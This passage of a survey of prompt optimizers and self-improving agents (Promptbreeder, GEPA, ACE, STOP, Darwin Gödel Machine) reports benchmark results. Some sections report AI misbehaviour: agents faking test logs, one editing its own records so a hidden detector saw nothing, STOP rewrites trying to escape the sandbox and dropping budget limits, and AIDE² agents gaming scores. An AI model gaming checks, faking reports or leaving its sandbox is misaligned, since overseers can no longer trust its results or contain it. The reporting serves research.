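
| Benchmark | Rewriting mutation prompts | Lamarckian mutation | Varied starting task prompts | Varied starting mutation prompts |
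|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub | −0.05 | −0.26 | −2.38 | −2.04 |
| AQuA-RAT | −0.79 | −3.00 | −6.47 | +0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | −1.66 | −2.33 | −13.68 | −2.38 |
| GSM8K | −4.14 | −4.68 | −13.01 | +4.81 |
| MultiArith | −4.36 | −8.12 | −9.92 | +2.13 |
| SingleEq | +1.79 | −1.22 | −5.52 | +0.03 |
| StrategyQA | −16.43 | −7.10 | −11.17 | −12.05 |
| SVAMP | −1.09 | −1.99 | −7.34 | −2.50 |

The first column shows the effect of rewriting the mutation prompts, which is Promptbreeder's central idea. Rewriting them helped on seven of eight benchmarks and added an average of 3.3 points across all eight, or 1.5 points without StrategyQA. The varied starting task prompts contributed the most, 8.7 points on average, but they have little to do with self-reference because their variety comes from two lists that people wrote.

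One part of the method, drawing each unit's first mutation prompt at random from the list of 56, clearly hurt performance. On GSM8K, the population scored 4.8 points higher when every unit started with the text of $H$ as its mutation prompt instead.

These runs were short, and the measure was the population's average training score, but a user would care about the best prompt's test score. Better mutation prompts might help more over a longer run, since their benefits should accumulate. A difference of a point or two between two small searches could also be chance.

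The researchers also recorded how often each mutation prompt led to a better task prompt in the GSM8K run. The wording of $H$, which had somehow entered the population, again did best, at 24%. The good-teacher prompt came third, almost word for word as a person had written it. "100 hints" and "A list of 100 hints", which come from the fresh-start operator, came last. The model seems to have written only two of the top six itself, both of them requests to simplify the instruction.

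Hyper-mutation looks better in a count of how often each operator produced a copy that outscored its parent. The version that writes a new mutation prompt did so 42% of the time, compared with 23% for the version that improves the existing one and 12% for ordinary direct mutation. But the first version doesn't use the old mutation prompt, so its success is stronger evidence that variety helps than that mutation prompts improve over time. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because scores on random batches vary so much that even an unchanged copy would often outscore its parent.

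In the 2023 version of the paper, Fernando and colleagues also tested a fixed mutation prompt on 24 simple language tasks, using APE's method of writing starting prompts and APE's single request for variations. The average score was about 45%, compared with 82% for the full system. The whole gap can't be attributed to the evolving mutation prompts, however, because the control also changed the starting prompts and Promptbreeder's score came from prompts with solved examples.

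### What a person can learn from "SOLUTION"

"SOLUTION" plausibly worked because that heading usually comes before a full worked answer in a textbook, so a model that simply continues text, as PaLM 2-L did, would be likely to write one. OPRO's "Alphabetical order of given words:" probably worked in a similar way. This explanation came after the score was known, and it doesn't account for the stray quotation mark at the end of the evolved prompt. Nobody would have predicted from it that "SOLUTION" would score 17 points higher than a careful request to reason step by step.

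Other winning prompts make even less sense. The second task prompt for AddSub was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." The run that started from "Write some text" ended with the prompts "frstpart" and "few it eomt", which scored 66.6% on GSM8K, as good as "Let's think step by step." in the same paper and better than the accurate problem description. So a good part of the score must come from the model and the fixed answer phrase, whatever the task prompts contain.

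Text from Promptbreeder's own rewriting process also ended up in the winning prompts. One of the GPT-3.5 prompts included an instruction to solve the problems "without using any words from the original instructions", which looks like the mutation prompt's rule for rewriting, not something meant for the math. The other included an instruction to give the final answer "in Arabic numeral format as 71", presumably left over from a particular problem. The false heading about descending scores also became a task prompt, for naming a word's first letter, and scored 100% when used with solved examples. Fernando and colleagues saw that task prompts often drift into nonsense when solved examples are present, because the examples then account for most of the performance.

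Promptbreeder selects prompts by score, so errors that don't lower the score can persist. For example, the researchers' description of CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, wrongly calls its questions math word problems. The winning prompts repeat the mistake and score 85.4%.

The ETHOS prompts, by contrast, are long and readable. They define hate speech, list criteria and tell the model to consider the speaker's intent and the audience. They also include a rule that humorous or satirical speech may not count as hate speech even if its language is harmful. That rule is a policy decision, and a company running a moderation service would want to know about it. A person can find it by reading the prompt and decide whether to keep it. The prompt "SOLUTION" contains no rules, so the only way to learn what it does is to read the model's answers.

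### EvoPrompt and later work

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also uses a population of prompts, but its rewriting instructions are hand-written and never change. It starts with prompts written by people, plus some variations by a model, and applies one of two standard methods. In the genetic algorithm, a model combines two parent prompts and then alters the result. In differential evolution, the model finds where two prompts differ, changes only those parts, merges them with the best prompt so far, and combines the result with an existing prompt.

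On seven text classification tasks with the small model Alpaca-7B, differential evolution averaged 77.1%, compared with 73.8% for APE and 71.1% for human-written prompts. On a task of separating subjective from objective sentences, accuracy was 75.6% when the rewriting rule told the model to change only the parts that differed between two prompts, and 69.9% when it could change everything. This supports Promptbreeder's aim, because it shows that a better rewriting rule can raise accuracy by several points. But Guo and colleagues designed the rule themselves, once for all their tasks. They also count readable prompts among their method's advantages.

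Later papers mostly treat the two systems as one family. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) describes both as evolutionary prompt optimization and singles out mutation prompts as Promptbreeder's key feature. *p1* (2026) classes both, along with the self-improving program STOP, as forms of search. Work on evolving the rewriting rule itself has continued mainly in systems that rewrite more than a prompt, such as Meta Context Engineering, which evolves skills for editing a model's whole context, and programs that rewrite their own improver in code.

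Promptbreeder is now used mainly as a baseline for newer methods. *DelvePO* (2025) compares its method with Promptbreeder, APE and EvoPrompt. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reran Promptbreeder on turning negative reviews into positive ones and vice versa, with GPT-4o writing the new prompts. The score combined content preservation, sentiment change and fluency. With Llama 3 8B as the task model, Promptbreeder scored 59.1, compared with 54.4 for a prompt of solved examples and 61.0 for the paper's own method. On GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, the scores were 10.2, 4.6 and 33.3 respectively.

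This confirms that Promptbreeder can improve on a simple prompt outside its creators' lab. It doesn't test the self-referential part, because nobody compared the run with one in which the mutation prompts stayed fixed, and a stronger model was rewriting prompts for a weaker one. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to reproduce the 18-point gain on GSM8K with a current model. That would be hard anyway, since current models solve nearly all of the benchmark's problems without a special prompt.

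## GEPA and ACE, which edit instructions after reading a record of mistakes

OPRO and Promptbreeder rely mostly on scores, which don't show how a task prompt failed. Each run also produces a record of the model's reasoning, its calls to other programs and any error messages. Newer optimizers read the full record of a failed attempt, along with a written explanation of what was wrong with it.

Reid Pryzant and colleagues published ProTeGi, an early method of this kind, in 2023. A model reads some errors, criticizes the task prompt, and edits it to address the criticism, while the search keeps the best few prompts at each step. Its designers called the criticism a "gradient", by analogy with the quantity used to decide how to adjust a model's weights in training. TextGrad (2024) works similarly, with one model criticizing outputs and another editing the prompt. According to *Error Taxonomy-Guided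 Prompt Optimization* (2026), TextGrad follows a single line of edits and keeps no alternatives.

DSPy is a framework for building programs out of several language-model calls, and it includes optimizers that tune all of a program's prompts. One of them, MIPROv2, writes candidate instructions and collects sets of solved examples. It learns mainly from overall scores, using a statistical model of past scores to decide which combinations of instructions and examples to try next.

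### One round of GEPA

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) came out in July 2025 and appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It splits its training cases into a feedback set, which the optimizer can read, and a validation set, from which it gets only scores. The pool of candidate prompts starts with one simple task prompt. Each round has five steps.

1. Choose a parent prompt from the pool.
2. Run it on three random feedback cases and save the full transcripts. For each case, the evaluator returns a score and a written comment, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the rules that the answer broke.
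3. Show the optimizer the prompt, the transcripts and the comments, and ask for a new version. If the system has several prompts, GEPA edits one per round, in turn.
4. Run the new version on the same three cases and discard it if the score doesn't go up.
5. Otherwise, run it on the whole validation set, record its score on every case, and add it to the pool.

GEPA has a budget of rollouts. A rollout is one run of the system on one case, including the scoring. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

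The meta-prompt in step 3 instructs the optimizer to find all the "niche and domain specific factual information" in the transcripts and put it in the new instructions, because the task model may not have it later. GEPA's prompts are therefore much longer than OPRO's one-line prompts. The optimizer also tends to copy any information about the scoring from the comments, as Yang and Li found on gpt-6. Researchers have since run GEPA on tasks with exploitable rewards.

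Step 4 is a weak filter, because a revision can pass with just one more right answer out of three. The validation set does most of the filtering and uses most of the rollouts. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tested variants of GEPA that ran 20 full validations instead of 30 and tried more revisions. One of these variants did best in seven of ten model-benchmark pairings. The paper also found that rounds in which the parent gets all three cases right are wasted, because they produce no mistakes to correct. *AdaGEPA* (2026) chose more carefully which examples the optimizer reads. With half the rollouts, its prompts beat those of a full GEPA run by 7.7 points on a test of tracking what a customer wants during a conversation.

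### A pool of prompts that each win somewhere

The simplest way to choose a parent is to take the prompt with the best average score, but the search can then get stuck. In one of GEPA's tests of this rule, the first edit produced a good prompt, and the optimizer spent the rest of the run failing to improve it.

GEPA looks at individual cases instead. Suppose the shop from earlier has four validation emails. Prompt A sorts emails 1, 2 and 3 correctly, prompt B sorts only email 4 correctly, and prompt C sorts emails 1 and 2 correctly. C is never better than A and is worse on email 3, so GEPA stops using it as a parent. B has a terrible average, but it stays because no other prompt gets email 4 right. Prompts that survive this test form what economists call a Pareto front. GEPA picks parents from it at random, with the probability

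$$P(\text{prompt } k) = \frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}$$

where $f_k$ is the number of validation cases on which prompt $k$ has the best score, counting ties. Here A is the parent three times out of four, and B once.

The pool helps prevent early convergence because it keeps a prompt whose rule solves an unusual case, even if the rest of that prompt is bad. The optimizer can return to B later and build on its rule for email 4, which would be lost if GEPA kept only the prompt with the best average score.

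Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways of choosing parent prompts on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Choosing parents from the Pareto front raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts. Always choosing the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping the top four prompts, in the style of ProTeGi, raised it by 5.1.

### One evolved prompt

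HotpotQA consists of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The system that GEPA optimized searches once, summarizes what it found, and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for the second query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

The prompt that GEPA evolved for GPT-4.1 Mini is several hundred words long. It explains that the second search should find documents the first one missed, and includes the rule "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question or restating known facts from summary_1." In the prompt's example, the first article covers the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, so the model should search for the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

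This advice came from the feedback. After each search, the evaluator listed the relevant documents that the system had not found yet, so the optimizer could see that the missing article was often about something broader than the first one. The parish example probably comes from a training question. The system's score on HotpotQA rose from 38.0 to 69.0, though GEPA had also rewritten its other prompts.

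### Comparison with reinforcement learning

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to the same problem, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts on each of six benchmarks and gave GEPA about as many rollouts as MIPROv2 used. The table shows test scores for Qwen3 8B.

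| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence about a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
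| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, and by 5.9 points on average. GRPO won on AIME, where mathematical skill probably matters more than knowing how the task works.

The "up to 35x fewer rollouts" in the GEPA paper's abstract comes from IFBench, where GEPA reached its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But on that benchmark GRPO made the model slightly worse, and GEPA improved it by only 1.7 points. Over full runs, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. The training sets had at most 150 examples, and Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO has used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. So the result is good evidence that GEPA learns more than GRPO from a little data, but it doesn't show how GEPA compares with a large training run.

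MIPROv2 is a closer comparison because it also doesn't change the model's weights. On GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average over the six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2 and 59.1 for TextGrad. GEPA's prompts were also much shorter, since MIPROv2 fills its prompts with solved examples. Prompts that GEPA evolved on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0 when used unchanged. The earlier test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed that not every GEPA prompt transfers this well.

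An optional step called Merge combines two prompt sets whose improvements are in different parts of the system. It added about a point on GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered the average on Qwen3 8B. On IFBench, the merged system scored 28.2, below the starting prompt's 36.9. IFBench tests types of instruction that don't appear in the training and validation cases, so the prompt that scored best in validation may have fit the types in those cases too closely.

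Some of GEPA's gains come from changing the format of the answers. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) ran GEPA with a DeepSeek reasoning model on the 500 math problems in MATH-500, and exact matches with the answer key rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt instructed the model to output only the final answer in a box and to give exact values instead of decimals. This turned near misses into matches and cut the average response time by 30%. These changes help anyone whose software reads the answers, but they don't mean that the model got better at math.

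GEPA can also lower accuracy. In *Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), GEPA started from a defective prompt on GSM8K, and accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%. If the run followed the standard procedure, the starting prompt stayed in the pool, so a worse prompt must have scored higher on validation.

Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to find harmful prompts, by reversing the score and asking for prompts that still described the task correctly. The winning prompt was an ordinary math prompt with added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. It lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the format instructions instead of a number. A person reviewing the prompt might find the trivia odd but probably wouldn't expect it to do so much damage.

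### Whether the pool is necessary

*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) removes most of GEPA's components. Its method, NPO, keeps a single prompt, with no population or Pareto front. A "teacher" model acts as the optimizer, reading feedback from rollouts and repeatedly revising the prompt. NPO matched or outperformed GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. In interactive games it was broadly competitive with GEPA, while GRPO did better on some of the tasks.

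This seems to contradict GEPA's own test, in which always editing the best prompt produced half the gain. Chang and Chen argue that elaborate search partly makes up for weak reasoning in the optimizer. A strong optimizer presumably makes fewer bad edits, so it has less need to keep alternative prompts. The two experiments also used different tasks and models, so both results may be right. Chang and Chen call their results preliminary, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites them alongside GEPA's to warn against a universal ranking of the methods.

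*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) uses an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its optimizer, with no fixed search procedure. Without being told to, the agent kept a tree of candidate prompts, went back to earlier branches when an edit failed, and checked for overfitting. It also chose its final prompt by looking at the whole history instead of taking the highest score. A strong model can evidently reproduce much of GEPA's search by itself, though its search is harder to predict than one that follows a fixed rule.

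The benefit of editing a parent prompt is uncertain. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested revisions only inside a chain of edits. They had no comparison in which every proposal starts again from the original prompt, so they can't separate the value of accumulated edits from the value of reading more feedback at once.

### ACE and its list of lessons

GEPA's new prompts replace the old ones. *Agentic Context Engineering* criticizes this approach, arguing that optimizers that favor concise instructions drop important details, such as how to use a particular tool. ACE's playbook is a list of separate lessons, so an update can add lessons without changing the others.

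The model plays three roles. As the Generator, it attempts a task using the playbook and marks which lessons helped or misled it. As the Reflector, it reads the transcript and works out what to learn from it. As the Curator, it turns this into a few new items, and ordinary code, not a language model, adds them to the playbook. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm. A cleanup step compares items by meaning and removes near-duplicates.

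In the shop's case, "If the customer asks for money back, choose returns" would be one item. After a message from a customer who paid the same bill twice ends up in the wrong folder, ACE would add an item about duplicate payments. The other items would stay the same, and a person could delete any they disagreed with.

ACE can build its playbook in advance from training cases, or while the agent is in use. In the second mode, the agent updates the playbook from each attempt at a task before starting the next task, without a person approving each lesson.

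ACE's developers tested it with DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, payments and music. The average score was 42.4 without a playbook, 46.4 with GEPA and 59.4 with ACE. ACE still scored 57.2 when the Reflector wasn't given the correct answers, because the agent can often tell from running its code whether something worked. Updating the playbook during use gave 59.5.

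The gains depend on that kind of feedback. On FiNER, a test of labeling items in financial documents, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7 to 78.3 when it had the correct answers in advance. When it learned during use without them, accuracy fell to 67.3, lower than with no playbook. The developers also had a Reflector insert harmful lessons on FiNER. One bad update in every five steps lowered accuracy from 78.3 to 76.1, while bad updates at every step lowered it to 66.7.

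ACE's developers ran the comparison with GEPA themselves, mostly on tasks where detailed knowledge helps. GEPA made its largest gains on HotpotQA, and ACE's developers acknowledge that short, general instructions often work better for tasks like it. On a test of writing database queries, the two scored nearly the same, with 52.9 for ACE and 52.2 for GEPA.

### Collapse under repeated rewriting

The strongest argument for small edits is a failure in another system, Dynamic Cheatsheet. It also collects lessons during use, but in the version tested, a model rewrites the entire collection after every task. On AppWorld, the text had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7. At the next step, the model cut it to a 122-token summary, and accuracy fell to 57.1, below the 63.7 the agent scored with no lessons. The ACE paper calls this context collapse.

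That is one run of one system, but they also tested the cause by removing the small updates from ACE. On the easier set of AppWorld tasks, the full system completed 76.2%, the version without small updates completed 67.3%, and the baseline with no playbook completed 63.7%. About 70% of ACE's gain on this measure therefore came from making small updates instead of rewriting the whole playbook.

GEPA also rewrites whole prompts, but it has some protection against collapse. A prompt that had lost nearly all its content would have to beat its parent on three cases to enter the pool, and the parent would still be available afterwards. Dynamic Cheatsheet has no such check, and one bad rewrite destroys the earlier content.

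ACE also adds lessons without first testing whether they raise the score, which makes it much cheaper to run. It relies instead on small edits and on counts of each lesson's helpful and harmful uses. In one AppWorld comparison, GEPA processed 204 million input tokens, 139 million of them for validation, while ACE processed 39 million. However, ACE's long playbook more than doubled the input tokens for each later task. In a test with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's caching cut the cost of these input tokens by about 83%.

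### Use in products

GEPA has spread quickly for a method from 2025. In its repository, its developers claim more than 50 production uses and name Shopify, Databricks, Dropbox and OpenAI, among others. The list seems to mix different kinds of use, since the OpenAI entry on GEPA's use-case page is a tutorial in OpenAI's developer guide. The developers also advertise 100 to 500 evaluations per run, far fewer than the 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts in the paper's experiments.

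The Dropbox case is the best documented. Dropbox uses a judge model to rate how relevant each search result is, and wanted to move it from OpenAI's o3 to the cheaper gpt-oss-120b. According to ZenML, GEPA read the cases where the judge and human raters disagreed and rewrote the judge's prompt. The GEPA page reports that the judge's error against human ratings fell by 45%, from 8.83 to 4.86, and that adapting to a new model now takes one or two days instead of one or two weeks. With the much smaller gemma-3-12b, the share of malformed outputs fell from 40% to under 3%.

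Databricks, a data company that helped develop GEPA, reports testing it alongside MIPROv2 on agents for businesses. GEPA is part of MLflow, a widely used tool for managing machine learning projects, and Databricks' *Optimize prompts tutorial* shows customers how to run it on a simple classification prompt. Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, used GEPA on a model that reviews conversations and gives structured verdicts. After more than 19 experiments with the settings, Decagon warned that results depend heavily on configuration.

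ACE's developers have published its code, so any company can add a playbook that grows while its agent is working.

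## Programs that rewrite their own improver

GEPA and ACE change a model's instructions, but people wrote the code that decides what to show the optimizer and which versions to keep. Promptbreeder can also change its mutation prompts, but the tournament around them is fixed. This surrounding code is also text, so a model that can program can edit it, as in STOP (2023) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025). Neither system changes the model's weights.

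### How STOP applies an improver to itself

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Eric Zelikman and colleagues define an *improver* as a program that takes a solution to a problem and a function that scores solutions, then uses a language model to produce a better solution. Their starting improver is only a few lines of handwritten code. It shows the model the current solution and a description of the scoring function, asks for several improved versions, scores them and returns the best.

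The solutions in STOP are pieces of code, and so is the improver. An improver can therefore work on its own source code, provided there is some way to score improvers. STOP does this by running the improver on a set of ordinary problems and averaging the scores of the solutions that come out:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the improver, $L$ is the language model, and $D$ is the set of problems, each with a scoring function $u$ and a starting solution $s$. For the shop, a loop that raised the email prompt's score from 78 to 86 would itself score 86. A rewritten loop that raised the same starting prompt's score to 90 would replace it.

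Each round then gives the current improver its own code as the solution and $\hat{u}$ as the scoring function:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

STOP scores an improver by how well it improves ordinary programs, and relies on a high-scoring improver also being good at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be.

### STOP's gains and where they carried over

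The main test problem was learning parity with noise. A program receives ten-bit strings, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of the bits has an odd number of ones, and a few of the labels are wrong. It then has to label new strings. The researchers picked this problem partly because solutions to better-known problems are easier to find online.

With GPT-4, the starting improver averaged 61% on new instances, and the average rose over the first rounds of self-improvement. With GPT-3.5, the average fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more. Some of GPT-3.5's strategies, such as replacing bits of text at random, did little damage to short solutions but ruined the improver's longer code. Results with Mixtral, an open model, also got worse, but more slowly because most of its edits were small and harmless.

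Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better GPT-4 improvers, taken after four rounds, on five problems that had not been used to select it. The table shows scores in percent.

| Problem | Starting solution | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance (a programming contest puzzle) | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Quadratic assignment (placing facilities cheaply) | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |
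| 3-SAT (satisfying a logical formula) | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Maxcut (splitting a network in two) | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |

The improved improver won on all five new problems, by 1.5 to 54 points. The test covered only one improved improver, chosen because it had done well, and the problems were all short algorithmic puzzles with exact scores. Still, this is decent evidence that STOP made a better improver of ordinary programs. The test didn't measure whether it was also better at rewriting improvers, which it would need to be for the gains to build on each other.

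GPT-4 mostly produced known search methods. The most common one kept a list of the best attempts and expanded those. GPT-4 also wrote genetic algorithms, much like the human-designed population search in Promptbreeder.

The researchers first put the budget, such as the number of model calls allowed, in the improver's own prompt. Rewritten improvers often left it out for "simplification", and programs that ignored the budget scored higher, so the loop favored them. The researchers then moved the budget out of the editable text. In a separate check of 10,000 rewrites by GPT-4, 0.42% included an attempt to run code outside the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Adding a warning didn't lower the rate.

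An early version of the scoring function also reported an accuracy of over 1,000% after an improver returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape. This was probably because the software compared every prediction with every answer instead of matching them one to one. With 20 test strings, that would make 400 comparisons, and about half would match by chance. Dividing 200 matches by 20 strings gives 1,000%.

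### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite can spoil the rest of a run. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps every version that still works. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from a simple coding agent, meaning a language model and the code around it, including its prompts and tools. Each round has four steps.

1. Pick a parent from the archive of earlier agents.
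2. Have a separate model (OpenAI's o1) read the logs of the parent's coding tests and suggest one new feature.
3. Have the parent add that feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. Put it in the archive if it works, even if it scores below its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

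where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the agent solved and $n$ is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solved 50% and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solved only 20% but has no children gets 0.047, so the search often goes back to weak agents it hasn't tried to build on. The final best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored below their own parents.

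In SWE-bench, an agent must fix real problems in public software projects. After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the 50 tasks used in the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so some of the gain on those 50 tasks came from luck or fitting the agent to them.

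The agent learned to replace one piece of text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model pick the best. The code that evolved on SWE-bench also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of the tasks with it and 19.0% with the starting code. The code that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the scores of two Claude models by only about a point each.

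These scores are now far below the best results. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a score of 93.3% on Polyglot, achieved this year with an open Qwen model. The DGM is still worth studying for its comparison of a self-editing improver with a fixed one.

### A self-editing improver against a fixed one

Zhang and colleagues ran reduced versions of the system on the same tasks. In one, the starting agent made all the changes, so the agents being edited got better but the editor didn't. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each version's best agent solved.

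| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Fixed improver | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

With a fixed improver, the DGM gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot. Letting the improver change raised those gains to 30 and 24 points. The extra 10 points on Polyglot amount to five tasks out of 50. Three repeats of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though these repeats did not include the fixed-improver version.

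About half of the full DGM's children on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with a third when the improver was fixed rather than self-edited. The archive mattered even more than self-editing, since almost all of the gain disappeared without it.

### A perfect score for false reports

When its context got very long, the model inside the SWE-bench agent sometimes made up a test log instead of running the tests. The log then became part of its context, and in later steps the model treated the tests as passed. Zhang and colleagues set the DGM to reduce these false reports. They wrote a detector, hid its code from the agent, and scored each version out of 2.

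Over 150 rounds, one version reached a score of 1.67 through changes that reduced the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two changes, but it had altered the agent's own record-keeping so that the detector had nothing to find, and the problem remained.

This did not show in the score. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the researchers caught it because the archive keeps a traceable record of every change, which let them see what the version had done to get its score.

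Two sensible precautions were already in place. The agent was told not to touch the part of the record that the detector relied on, and it couldn't read the detector. Hiding the detector did help, since the agent gamed it more often when it could see it. But the detector worked from records produced by the agent's own code, which the agent could edit, so keeping the detector fixed didn't offer much protection.

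### Successors with an editable improving procedure

The DGM's step 2 is hand-written and never changes. The DGM also assumes that an agent that scores better on the benchmark will be better at modifying itself, which is reasonable when the benchmark consists of coding tasks but not when it consists of grading essays. Even in coding, a higher score doesn't always mean better self-modification. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, because an agent's own benchmark score is a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement.

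*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into one program that can edit all of itself. People still fixed the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the DGM. Its gains were clearer in predicting whether conferences accepted research papers (a score of 0.710 on held-out papers) and in writing reward functions to train a simulated robot (0.372). With a fixed improver, the scores were 0.0 and 0.213. A DGM that the researchers had adapted to these tasks by hand scored 0.590 and 0.348, which was not significantly worse than the new system.

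The starting agent scored 0.0 because it gave its verdicts in a format that the evaluator couldn't read, so part of the early improvement came from fixing the format.

The program also added tools for its own use, including a log of scores across versions and a memory of what had worked. In one note, it recorded that the last change to the paper-review prompt had overcorrected and made the agent accept almost everything.

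Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested a more expensive system, AIDE². It rewrites an agent that does machine learning research, and in eight days it accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. On four benchmarks not used in the selection, the final agent matched or beat the company's own product, which engineers had developed over two years. On a separate set of tasks, it gamed its scores in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the starting agent, possibly because AIDE² accepted rewrites based on scores that the agent never saw.

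Despite the paper's title, the human-built product proposed the rewrites throughout the main run. The researchers also tried one of the evolved agents in that role. It kept finding improvements, but the results were noisy and more runs would have cost too much, so they couldn't tell whether it was better than the human-built one.

None of these systems rewrites its own evaluator. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve as well, but a new evaluator must pass a check against a fixed reference before the system adopts it.

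### Whether better improvers compound

A self-improving system compounds if each improver is better than the last at producing the next one, so that the gains grow. A rising benchmark score doesn't prove this, because a fixed improver can also raise a score for many rounds. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, propose a *swap test*, which gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget and compares what they produce. If the later improver's lead kept growing over a series of swap tests, that would be evidence of compounding.

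Chen and colleagues coded 114 papers on self-improving systems and found 26 that claimed a better improver, but only four of those ran a swap test with matched budgets. The DGM's comparison with a fixed improver shows that letting the improver change helped over a whole run. It doesn't count as a swap test because the two runs soon had different agents to work on, so it can't isolate how good the later improvers were.

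*Hyperagents* comes closer. The researchers froze improvers that had evolved on paper review and robotics, then gave them 50 rounds on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad math problems. The best agents they produced scored 0.630, while those from the original improver scored 0.0. Transferring only the improver gave 0.620, and transferring only the task-solving part gave 0.100, so nearly all of the benefit came from the improver. As in paper review, the evaluator could not read the starting agent's answers, so the original improver's 0.0 mostly means that it usually failed to fix this problem.

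The lead mostly disappeared in a longer run of 200 rounds, in which the improvers could keep changing. The system that started from an evolved improver reached 0.640 and the one that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues write that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) directly compares an original improver with a rewritten one by swapping them on the same system under the same budget. The rewritten improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Both then continued, and by the fifth round the gain per round had fallen to 1.4 points with the rewritten improver and 0.7 with the original. The rewritten improver still gained twice as much, but its lead per round had shrunk from 2.3 points to 0.7. The paper describes this as a later plateau and a higher ceiling.

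*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that an agent that edits itself using a frozen model must reach diminishing returns if the set of changes it can make stays the same and quality has an upper limit. The agent can avoid this only if that set keeps expanding, for example because it writes itself a debugging tool that makes new fixes possible.

Some of the gains may also come from using more computation. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study in which automatically rewriting an agent's code didn't consistently beat using more computation on each answer with the same budget. A self-improving system that runs for two weeks should have to beat that alternative, but many comparisons with a fixed improver don't include it.

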